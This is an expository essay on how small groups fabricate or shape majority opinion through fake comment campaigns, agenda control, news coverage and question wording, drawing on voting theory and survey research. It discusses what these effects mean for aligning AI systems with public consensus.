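# Can a small group manufacture majority opinion? Agenda control, framing, information control and what they mean for aligning AI to public consensus

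## What counts as a majority opinion, and how a small group can be behind one

Public opinion is the views that people in a society hold on matters they debate and that have real consequences for them. Politicians, companies and campaigners usually appeal to it in the form of a majority, saying that most people want or oppose a certain law. *The Psychology of Public Opinion* (Howe and Krosnick) dates the first published opinion poll to 1824, when a Pennsylvania newspaper covered voters' views of John Quincy Adams and Andrew Jackson. Pollsters now measure opinion on social and political issues in more than 90% of countries.

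A majority may hold a view because its members came to it on their own, or because a small group worked to bring them to it. Sometimes a view only appears to have majority support. Political scientists, philosophers and public relations practitioners have argued for about a century over how much of public opinion small groups produce, and whether that is bad. The argument now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because some developers base their systems' behaviour on what groups of people agree on.

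### Four meanings of "what the majority thinks"

Scholars do not agree on what public opinion is. Howe and Krosnick list several definitions in use: the sum of individual answers in a poll, the majority view, the general consensus of a society, and the sceptical position that there is no such thing, only a projection that political elites and the media use for their own ends. For finding out who is behind a majority, a different division is more useful. "Most people think X" can refer to any of these:

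- private opinion, which is what people think whether or not they tell anyone;
- stated opinion, which is what they say to neighbours, interviewers or officials;
- perceived opinion, which is what people believe that other people think;
- recorded opinion, which is what some instrument registers: a poll, a vote, a file of public comments, or a dataset of preferences for training an AI system.

The first two can differ even in a well-run survey. In an experiment that Howe and Krosnick describe, researchers asked people about a proposed environmental clean-up plan. Some respondents wrote their answer on paper and dropped it into a sealed box, while others said theirs aloud to the interviewer. More people admitted to having no opinion when they could answer privately, and the gap was widest among those with the least schooling. So some people in a spoken survey give an opinion only because an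 interviewer is waiting for one. The experiment doesn't show whether the spoken answers lean to one side.

All four differed from one another in a 2017 US dispute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, planned to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster speeds. It invited comments and received more than 22 million. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to a New York Attorney General investigation that Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The largest broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, had paid for a campaign that produced nearly 8.5 million of the fakes and half a million letters to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*. The same article reports that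 there were fake comments on both sides. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 7.7 million apparently came from a single college student in California. Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, found that some of the fakes used the names of real people, including journalists, senators and people who had died.

That was the recorded opinion. To estimate the stated opinion, Singel's study at Stanford set aside the automated submissions and kept about 800,000 comments with unique wording. In a manual reading of 1,000 of these, all but three opposed the FCC's action (Education Week, 2018). That 99.7% describes people who cared enough to write to a regulator in their own words, and such people are unusual. It probably also leaves out many real people who signed a form letter, since the Attorney General's count implies some four million comments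 that were not fake, about five times as many as the study kept. Neither count measures what Americans in general privately thought about the repeal. The industry campaign worked on perceived opinion. The Attorney General's office described it as passing off directed submissions as "genuine, unpaid public support", which is a message for regulators, legislators and reporters who wonder what everyone else wants.

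### Fabricated and shaped majorities

A fabricated majority is an appearance or record of majority support that does not match what the people concerned think. The broadband comments were an attempt at one. A shaped majority really does hold a view, but because of what a small group did. Suppose the companies had instead spent their money on advertisements that convinced most Americans the rules were raising their bills. Millions of people might then have written to the FCC sincerely, and any honest poll would have found that most Americans agreed with them.

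An investigator who suspects that a majority was fabricated can compare the record with the people it is supposed to represent, for example by checking whether the named person wrote a comment or whether a confidential survey of a random sample gives the same answer. These checks don't require explaining why people hold their opinions. They can't detect a shaped majority, because its members really do hold the opinion on record. Detecting one requires causal evidence about what people would have thought if the group had done nothing. Researchers can estimate this by randomly choosing who sees a message, or by comparing places that a campaign reached with places that it missed. The estimates have a margin of error and are usually open to dispute.

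The cures differ for the same reason. Officials can strike out forged comments, verify identities or hold a secret ballot. To treat a shaped majority in this way would mean throwing out the sincere views of real people because they had acquired them in the wrong manner, and whoever had the authority to do that would be a small group with a good deal of power over the outcome. The remedies that remain act earlier, on the options, facts and arguments that people meet while they are making up their minds. (The two kinds can also run into each other, when people adopt a view because they have been fooled into thinking that most others hold it.)

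### A century of dispute

Most of the classic writing on the subject is about shaped majorities. The American journalist Walter Lippmann supplied its best-known phrase, "the manufacture of consent", in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that democratic theory had grown up around small communities whose members knew their own affairs at first hand. A citizen of Boston had no such knowledge of Virginia, let alone of China, and depended on reports. Leaders controlled much of the access to those reports: "Every official is in some degree a censor." Lippmann thought psychological research and modern communications had turned the old art of creating consent into a regular part of popular government. In a gentler form he described, leaders consult their subordinates just enough "to make them feel that they have freely willed the result", although many of those who agree have neither the time nor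 the background to judge the choices before them. He did not regard all of this as sinister, but he wanted better-organised knowledge to guide it.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that groups "with an ax to grind" can shape the will of the people and, within wide limits, even create it. He thought this was possible because experience corrects people's wants in daily life but not in national and foreign affairs. Shoemakers' advertising may have helped create the desire for shoes, but buyers wear the shoes, find out what they like, and make the want their own. Citizens put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, where players suffer at once for their mistakes. Schumpeter concluded that people who analyze politics find "largely not a genuine but a manufactured will". He made partial exceptions for local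 affairs and issues that directly affect voters' finances, which implies that a small group should find it easiest to move opinion on matters remote from people's own lives. He supported his claim with observation and analogies from advertising and crowd psychology, but did not measure the effect.

Edward Bernays, a public relations consultant, promoted the shaping of public opinion, which Schumpeter had presented as a weakness of democracy, as a professional service. His 1947 essay "The Engineering of Consent" recommended studying the public first and then working through group leaders and others who shaped opinion. The American Tobacco Company had hired him in 1928 to get more women to smoke in public, and he linked cigarettes with women's emancipation by calling them "torches of freedom" at a parade in New York. Popular accounts credit the campaign with helping to break the taboo. However,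 the later change in custom is weak evidence of how much influence Bernays had, and practitioners have an interest in making large claims. One reviewer of his later book on the subject complained that it gave readers false hopes about public relations.

In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Edward Herman, a professor of finance, and the linguist Noam Chomsky moved the argument from individual persuaders to the structure of the American news business. Their "propaganda model" has five filters through which news must pass: the profit interests of large owners, dependence on advertisers, reliance on government and corporate sources, "flak" (organised complaints, lawsuits and other punishment for unwelcome coverage), and anti-communism. The filters need no conspiracy or orders, because an editor who wants to keep advertisers and official sources will avoid certain stories. For the question of majorities,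 the main objection is that the model concerns what the media publish, not what audiences come to believe. Herman accepted this limit, replying that the model was a theory of media behaviour, not of media effects. One-sided coverage is therefore evidence that a condition for shaping opinion is present, but a separate test is needed to show that it did shape opinion.

Schumpeter recognized the most serious difficulty with all such theories. He conceded in a footnote that genuine wills are also the result of past influences, "propagandist influences included", and that the line between a genuine and a manufactured will is hard to draw. If every opinion has outside causes, we can't object to one merely because a small group caused it.

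### Influence and manipulation

The idea that germs cause disease started with a few researchers, and the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes began as minority causes. The majorities that eventually agreed with them count as shaped on the definition above, but few people would call them fraudulent. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) explains what sets such cases apart from manipulation. Rational persuasion also leads people away from what they were going to do, but by helping them fit their choices to the facts or examine the values behind those choices, which leaves them at least as much in charge of their decisions as before. Manipulation changes what people do without giving them that help.

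Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, and they have proposed several ways to recognise it. The political theorist Robert Goodin asked whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against what its targets would otherwise have chosen. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A third proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives counterexamples to all three. Most people count nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, yet neither is secret or dishonest, and the target can think clearly about whether to give in. And if every appeal to feeling counts as bypassing reason,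 then a graphic warning about smoking is manipulative too.

The marks give conflicting results for the famous "Daisy" ad, which Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign broadcast in 1964. In the ad, a small girl counts flowers, a nuclear explosion follows, and a voice-over insinuates that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. The ad is a stock example of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Its purpose wasn't hidden either, since viewers could tell that the campaign wanted them to vote against Goldwater. The third mark is hard to apply because the ad worked on fear, but a fear of nuclear war is relevant to choosing who will command the weapons.

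Keith Dowding, a political theorist, has proposed a test of sincerity, under which persuaders should offer only reasons that they themselves accept and arouse only fears that they share on the same grounds. The ad passes this test if Johnson's people really were afraid of Goldwater. Noggle objects that dozens of people may work on a single advertisement, and it is unclear whose beliefs should count. This is a serious problem for judging organised campaigns, where the copywriter, the client and the spokesman may all believe different things. James Fishkin, who studies public deliberation, looks at the audience instead. In his account, a message has manipulated someone if it changes her views in a way that she would not accept after thinking about it under good conditions. This suggests something to observe, though the result depends heavily on who decides which conditions are good. Since no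 test covers every case, it is more informative to say exactly what a campaign did, such as lying about who was speaking or hiding an option, than to argue over whether the whole campaign was manipulative.

### Why the origin of a consensus matters for AI

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend and in keeping with values they would endorse. A language model, which learns from enormous quantities of writing to produce text, can respond to the same request bluntly or cautiously, with or without a moral judgement, and by helping or refusing. Its developer has to prefer some of these responses and train the model towards them. The developer can check which answer to an arithmetic question is right, but nobody can check in that way whether the model should help to write an attack advertisement or how it should discuss abortion. Those choices have to come from somebody's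 values.

Consensus-based alignment is any method that sets an AI system's behaviour by what a group of people agree on or prefer in aggregate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, raters compare pairs of responses and training pushes the model towards the kind they favour. Alternatively, members of the public may vote on rules for the system to follow. The attraction is that a few engineers no longer impose their own morality on millions of users. But the training process has access only to recorded opinion. If a small group has filled the record with its own views, the model will learn that group's wishes, and the developer can say in good faith that it followed the majority. The same happens if participants sincerely hold views that a small group gave them, even though the record is then accurate. The developer also chooses the questions, the participants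 and the counting rule, so it can be the small group itself, perhaps without meaning to be. The finished model may also talk with far more people than took part, and could spread what it learned from the participants.

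## Choosing which questions and options the public considers

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions and options a group considers, and in what order. Someone who holds it can determine the result of an honest vote without changing any voter's mind. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly exactly when this is possible in committees, legislatures and referendums. Their results don't apply directly to a whole country, where no single person or body sets the agenda. But newspapers and broadcasters influence which problems people think about, and researchers have tried to measure how much.

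### Voting cycles

Suppose three committee members rank three plans like this:

- Voter 1: A over B over C
- Voter 2: B over C over A
- Voter 3: C over A over B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no overall favorite, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

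The chair puts two of the three plans to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. She can make any plan win by holding it back until the second vote. If she wants A, she puts B against C first. B wins, and A then beats B. To get B, she starts with C against A, and to get C, she starts with A against B.

This works as long as members vote at each step for the plan they like better. If they look ahead, voter 2 sees that B would beat C but then lose to A, which she likes least. She votes for C, and C wins both rounds. But the chair can still get A from members who look ahead by starting with C against A instead. They know that B would beat C in the final but lose to A, so the first vote is really a choice between B and A, and voters 1 and 3 choose A.

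Two researchers encountered agenda control in a flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to keep for its members. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that the agenda alone can control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide a range of circumstances. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), treats the effect as clear in experiments that severely restrict conversation among the members. This limits the finding considerably, because people who can talk beforehand may notice what the chair is doing and agree on a plan of their own.

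### How far a sequence of votes can lead

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that cycles like the one produced by the three rankings above are the normal case once policies differ in more than one respect, such as spending on roads and spending on schools. Each possible budget can be treated as a point on a map, where each voter has a favourite point and prefers nearer points to more distant ones. Unless some point can survive a majority vote against every other, which requires a very unusual arrangement of favourites, a chain of majority votes connects any two points. Whoever makes the proposals can therefore start from the present budget and reach any other, however extreme, provided that she knows the voters' preferences and they vote sincerely at each step.

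McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more varied preferences. He required only that preferences be continuous, so that a tiny change in policy makes a tiny difference to a voter, and that no two voters have identical preferences over any range of similar policies. Under these conditions, an agenda can even lead a group to an outcome that is worse for everyone than some alternative.

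For example, suppose a chair and three voters share $100. Only the chair can propose how to divide the money, but the chair cannot vote.

| | Chair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After proposal 1 | 38 | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| After proposal 2 | 67 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| After proposal 3 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each proposal gives two of the three voters a dollar more than they had, so each passes by two to one. At the end, the chair has $97 and the voters together have $3, down from $90.

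These voters are short-sighted, but foresight doesn't always protect voters from the setter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies voters who look ahead and a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last result and can't commit to future proposals. It proves that, given enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy if every other policy has some alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. Theorists had thought for some time that foresight would protect voters, and it does limit what the setter can get if she must announce her whole agenda before voting begins.

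The table shows why. If voters 2 and 3 reject the first proposal to keep their $30 each, the chair still has two rounds left, which is enough to reach the line that gives them $0 and $1. If they accept it, she goes on to the last line, where they get $1 and $2. So they both vote for the first proposal, even though it immediately takes everything voter 3 has. An agreement to reject every offer would protect all three voters, but each offer gives two of them a reason to break it.

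For divisions of this kind under simple majority rule, Ali and colleagues found that three rounds are enough. But the result depends on having a last round. They cite earlier models in which negotiations can go on forever and the setter's power is severely limited, and they conclude that a setter gains by inventing a deadline. She may also gain by bundling issues. When policies are represented as points in space, the theorem generally requires at least three dimensions, so a setter facing a dispute about one issue can attach it to others, including ones everyone considers settled.

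### What holds the agenda setter back

In practice the setter seldom has this much freedom. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that she has to know everyone's preferences, and that voters have to be willing to switch sides for a negligible gain. They also use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side, to mark the centre of opinion. The smaller the yolk, the more votes a setter needs to move policy away from the centre, and the more wildly her proposals have to swing across the map. Legislators would probably become suspicious after dozens of such proposals. Moving policy towards the centre is much easier.

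The setter's power also depends on voting procedure. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary rules normally put the status quo to the vote last, so any proposal that wins has to beat it directly. The setter then can't lead voters through a long chain of votes, and she does best by offering the policy she likes most among those that a majority prefers to the status quo. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, however, argues that theorists had underestimated setters' power by studying only one type of agenda. Congress often uses other types, and once these are included, the order of business has more influence, even over people who vote strategically.

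Some disagreements can't produce a cycle. Preferences are "single-peaked" when the options lie along a single scale, such as low to high spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The favourite of the median voter, who has half the others on each side, then beats every alternative, whatever the order of the votes. The three committee members' preferences don't fit any such scale, because whichever plan goes in the middle, one of them ranks it last. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered a rule that gets a similar result in more complicated cases by having legislators vote on one dimension at a time, such as roads first and schools afterwards.

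### A single offer

When voters' preferences are single-peaked, the order of the votes doesn't change the outcome, but leaving out the option they want still can. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who makes one proposal, which voters must accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback that the official doesn't control takes effect.

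Suppose the median voter wants to spend 50 on schools, the school superintendent wants 100, and the budget stays at its present 30 if the superintendent's proposal fails. If the median voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she will accept any budget from 30 to 70, since 70 is as far above 50 as 30 is below it. The superintendent therefore proposes 70, and it passes. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Otherwise he would propose 69.) A proposal of 50 would have beaten 70, but nobody other than the superintendent could put it on the ballot.

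In general, if the median voter wants *m* and the fallback *q* is below that, the superintendent can get 2*m* − *q*, or his own favourite if that is lower. The worse the fallback is for voters, the more he can get. With a fallback of 0 he gets 100, with 40 he gets 60, with 48 he gets 52, and with 50 he can gain nothing. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if an official can impose some tax without asking them, because he can no longer threaten them with a fallback of 0. For the same reason, they doubted "zero-base" budgeting, under which a government programme loses its whole budget unless legislators renew it. Legislators who are unwilling to end the programme may have to accept an expensive version of it.

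They suggested a test in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval to spend above a legal limit based on their 1916 spending. If officials competed to please the median voter, a figure from 1916 shouldn't affect later budgets. If officials used the fallback as a threat, districts with a low limit should spend more than similar districts with a high one. The 1978 article makes this prediction but doesn't report the result.

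In the school example, the vote accurately shows that a majority prefers spending 70 to spending 30. Nobody forged a ballot or changed a voter's mind. But if the superintendent announces that most people want to spend 70, that majority is fabricated, because most would rather spend 50. A survey that also offered 50 would reveal this, and it is worth running the same check on any consultation whose organisers chose the prompts.

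Open amendment would remove the superintendent's advantage, because any member could propose 50. With several issues at once, though, it can bring the cycles back, and Romer and Rosenthal saw a guaranteed decision as an advantage of a controlled agenda. Letting millions of voters amend the text of a referendum is also hardly practical. Lupia (1992) therefore examined when referendums serve the majority and when they serve well-organised minorities that control the agenda. In his model, voters know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants, but they may have credible endorsements to guide them.

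It is uncertain how often real officials have as much power as the superintendent. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, conceded that the model he had helped to invent "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". In the example, the superintendent knows exactly what voters want, everyone turns out, and there is only one vote. If a second vote were possible, voters who expected him to propose 60 after a defeat would have good reason to reject 70.

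### Issues that never come to a vote

Now suppose that the current budget is 80 and the median voter still wants 50. No increase can pass, so the superintendent does best to propose nothing. A majority would vote for a cut, but no vote takes place, so there is no record of this majority.

"Two Faces of Power" (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, made inaction of this kind central to the study of power. It responded to Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961). Dahl looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and counted as influential those who successfully initiated proposals. Different people were influential on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method detects power only where there is a decision to study. A group can also use a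 community's values, myths and procedures to limit politics to "safe" issues, so that a threatening proposal never reaches the council. They later called this "nondecision-making".

The objection is sound but hard to apply. An issue may be missing from the agenda because someone kept it off or because hardly anyone cares about it, and the council's minutes look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs signs of a blocked demand, such as complaints made elsewhere, petitions that officials refused to hear, or a confidential survey showing that many residents wanted action. Steven Lukes later argued that power can also shape what people want. If it does, they have no complaint to make, and even these signs won't appear.

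### News coverage and public attention

People can hardly demand action on a problem they have never heard of. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. McCombs and Shaw ran the first well-known test of this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign, reported in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Meanwhile, they measured how much space and time each issue received in the nine newspapers, magazines and television newscasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news.

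The two lists matched almost perfectly. The correlation between voters' priorities and the media's emphasis was +.967 for major news items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be an exact match. But each correlation probably rests on only a handful of points, because it compares issues rather than people, and McCombs and Shaw's breakdown of issue coverage has only five (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights). The correlations also don't show that any particular voter took her priorities from the news she saw. In a later summary of the research, McCombs reported that the vast majority of such comparisons give correlations of +.50 or better, which is still strong but much less striking.

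Even a strong correlation between news coverage and public concern doesn't show that the coverage caused the concern. To attract readers, editors may print what readers already care about, or a war may alarm both editors and readers. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that they had not proved their case, but argued that few voters see national politics except through the media. They added that none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill, so the outlets were unlikely to be copying its residents. But the outlets could have been following concerns that Chapel Hill shared with the rest of the country. Tracking coverage and opinion over several years helps somewhat because it can show which moved first, though a real event can still drive both.

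An experimenter can rule out these explanations by deciding what people see. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven $20 to watch television news on four successive days. The participants believed they were watching the previous evening's network broadcast, but the researchers had added real stories from an archive and cut others. In the first experiment, 13 people saw a total of 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defences over the four days, and 15 people saw none. Those who saw the stories ranked defence sixth among eight national problems beforehand and second afterwards. The other group's ranking of defence stayed about the same.

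A second experiment with 44 people found a similar effect for pollution, which rose from fifth to second, and a smaller one for defence, which rose from sixth to fourth. Stories about inflation had no effect, probably because viewers already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20 on average. People who knew more about politics argued with the stories more, and those who argued more changed their views less. The effects lasted at least until the final questionnaire, a day after the last broadcast. But the samples were very small, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people instead of individuals, which makes chance differences between the groups more likely.

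The same experiments tested "priming", in which news coverage changes the standards by which people judge a politician. Suppose every voter scores a president 8 out of 10 on foreign affairs and 3 on the economy. If voters weight the two equally, his overall score is 5.5. If foreign news leads them to give foreign affairs four-fifths of the weight, his score rises to 7, and if the economy gets four-fifths, it falls to 4. A majority can therefore turn for or against him without any voters changing the score they give him on either subject.

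Iyengar and colleagues looked for this in ratings of President Jimmy Carter. In the second experiment, the correlation between viewers' ratings of Carter on defence and their ratings of his overall performance was .88 among those who saw the defence stories and .53 among the rest. The correlations for pollution (.63 against .42) and inflation (.63 against .39) were also higher among viewers who saw stories on those problems. The first experiment gave mixed results. Viewers who saw the defence stories relied more on defence when they rated Carter's overall performance, but much less when they rated his competence.

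*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports a trial in which real outlets published to a real audience, something neither earlier experiment tested. Groups drawn from 48 mostly small media outlets wrote and published articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on dates the researchers chose at random. Because the dates were random, neither a surge of public interest nor an outside event could explain a consistent rise in discussion after publication. The articles increased Twitter discussion of each broad policy area by about 62.7% of a day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. That averages around 9% a day, which is a lot for a few small outlets.

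Posts record only what people who choose to post say they think. Twitter in 2017 and network television in 1981 are also poor guides to who sets the public's agenda in 2026. The trial is strongest on the question of direction. King (2018), in a talk of the same title, explained that researchers can seldom randomise what the media publish, so they look for accidents that come close to random assignment. Some have compared towns that received Fox News early with towns that got it later, or homes within reach of a new television mast with homes where a hill blocked the signal. Such comparisons are more realistic than laboratory experiments, but the places may differ in other ways.

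All of these designs can show that coverage can lead public attention. They don't show how much of the ordinary news agenda leads the public and how much follows it, and both can happen at once. A small group with a political aim also may not be able to use the effect. Iyengar and colleagues thought that newsroom routines, internal power struggles and commercial pressure determine what editors cover, leaving little room for political motives. An outside group would have to bypass those editors, or persuade them to cooperate, as King and colleagues did.

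## Choosing how a question is worded

After an official or a pollster has decided what to ask the public, describing the same matter in different words can still change people's answers. This change, called a framing effect, can be large enough to turn a minority into a majority, partly because many people don't have an answer ready when asked.

### Answers without opinions

In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same sample of Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964). On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from votes on bills that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept to their side.

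Converse noticed that answers from the first interview predicted answers in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answers should have predicted less well. The pattern fits a population in which some people never change their answer and everyone else answers at random. For example, if 6 people in 20 have fixed views and the other 14 toss a coin each time, an average of 13 will give the same answer in any two interviews, because the 6 always match and half of the 14 match by chance.

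This model almost perfectly fitted the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it, although politicians had fought over it for years. The model fitted the other questions less well, probably because a few people really were changing sides.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no settled opinion on the question. The people whose ratings train AI models can give non-attitudes too. Critics, including the political scientist Christopher Achen, replied that most people do have stable attitudes, but vague questions make those attitudes hard to report. One of Converse's findings partly answers this objection. People who had brought up a subject on their own elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions about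 it, so the wording can't have been hopelessly vague.

### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people carry around reasons for both sides of an issue, rather than a fixed attitude or no opinion at all. In their account, a question brings some of these reasons to mind, especially ones people have thought about recently, and people answer by averaging whatever they recall. Zaller developed the idea further in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

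Suppose a woman knows six reasons to raise defence spending and four reasons not to. In a hurried interview she recalls only one, with each equally likely to come to mind, and answers accordingly. She will say yes to more spending 60% of the time. If she is asked twice, her answers will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though her views haven't changed. Now suppose the question mentions waste at the Pentagon, which makes each reason against twice as likely to come to mind as each reason for. Her chance of saying yes falls to 6 in 14, or 43%. If the whole country were like her, the new wording would turn a 60% majority for more spending into a 57% majority against it.

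Real answers are about as unstable as hers. Zaller and Feldman give two examples from 1980 in which Americans answered the same question in January and June. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Interviewers had added "or haven't you thought about this?" to each question, but in January only 9% chose that option on relations with Russia and 17% on government services.

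A study in 1987 looked directly at the reasons. Interviewers asked 457 people in May, and 360 of them again in June, about government job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Among respondents who answered first and then said what had gone through their minds, between 36% and 48% showed some sign of being torn, depending on the issue. Among those who had to talk about the issue before answering, about 75% did. One teacher firmly supported more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

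When people explained themselves right after answering, the balance of their remarks matched their answers closely, with an average correlation of .70. They may have been justifying an answer they had just given, which weakens this evidence. When they talked first and answered afterwards, the correlation was about .40.

The theory also explains why earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. A pollster could have obtained either result, without any biased wording, by choosing which question to ask first.

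### Two descriptions of the same facts

The best-known framing experiment doesn't give people any new reasons. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between these programmes:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
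- Program B: a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

Another group chose between these:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives should therefore choose A or C, and someone who would rather try to save everyone should choose B or D. But 72% of the first group chose the certain option (A), and 78% of the second group chose the gamble (D). Depending on the wording, either programme could have gone to the government with large majority support.

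One objection is that the descriptions aren't quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this with 1,697 Americans, 477 of whom chose between options that spelled out every outcome. Part of the effect comes from the mismatched descriptions, but some of it remained when the descriptions were complete.

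Other researchers have repeated the original experiment many times. In 2014, 36 teams ran it together and found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a version about lifting COVID restrictions, which 1,000 Americans answered in autumn 2020. Gaines expected people to take the choice more seriously during a real epidemic. The gap between the two wordings was about 5 percentage points, down from about 50 in the original, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

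Gaines's other evidence doesn't support concluding from this that framing stops working when the stakes are real. He compared his result with 11 others from 2020, most of which showed effects at least as large as the 36 teams had found. In his own sample, people who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a bigger gap (about 20 points) than people who didn't, though the first group was too small to be sure. He had also repeated the number 600 when describing the certain option, which may have helped people see that the programmes were equally good on average. The disease effect is real but smaller than it appeared in 1981, and nobody can yet say exactly when it will occur.

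### Wordings that bring up different considerations

Most political framing instead works by mentioning one true consideration and leaving out another. In a 2007 review of framing research, Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe a survey about whether to let a hate group hold a rally. 85% of people were in favour when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

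A rally can involve both free speech and violence, so someone could reasonably give more weight to whichever one the interviewer had just mentioned. In the disease problem, by contrast, the two versions contain the same information, so any reason to prefer the gamble in one is equally a reason to prefer it in the other.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether two wordings ask the same question. Chong and Druckman also report that about 20% of Americans thought the country spent too little on "welfare", while about 65% thought it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". A pollster might use the two terms for the same programmes, but many respondents may associate "welfare" with people who could work and don't. Those respondents would be answering a question about different recipients.

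### Do the errors cancel out?

In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that the public can have sensible and stable opinions even if individuals answer erratically. One person's mistaken yes cancels another's mistaken no, and what remains reflects what people actually want. In the 1980 interviews, for example, about half the respondents changed their answer on Russia, but the share who wanted to cooperate was 41% in January and about 43% in June.

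Suppose 40 out of 100 people have settled views on a proposal, 24 for it and 16 against. The other 60 split evenly when the question is worded neutrally, but only 30% of them say yes when the wording is hostile.

| Wording | Settled, for | Unsettled, for | Total for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Hostile | 24 | 18 | 42 |

The majority has flipped, although nobody with a settled opinion has changed their mind. A less effective hostile wording would be enough, since support falls below half once 25 of the 60 say yes instead of 30.

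Page and Shapiro's argument that random errors cancel out works for the first row. If the 60 decide by tossing coins, the total will usually land within about four people of 54, and in a country of a million the coin tosses would shift the result by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The errors in the second row don't cancel out, because hostile wording pushes everyone in the same direction. It lowers the result by 12 points whether the pollster asks a hundred people or a million.

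Page and Shapiro recognized this exception and discussed how governments and the media might mislead the public as a whole. Much of their evidence is also largely unaffected by it, because they tracked answers to identically worded questions over many years. If a slanted question lowers measured support by 12 points every time, a rise from 42% to 47% still means that support has gone up by 5 points. This assumes that the number of unsettled people hasn't changed, and the trend doesn't show whether a majority exists now.

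The example suggests that a result is better protected from hostile wording when more people have settled views. If 80 of the 100 had settled views in the same proportions (48 for, 32 against), the same wording would still leave 54 in favour. Wording is therefore most dangerous on questions that few people have thought about, so a consultation on an obscure technical matter deserves more suspicion than a poll on a familiar dispute.

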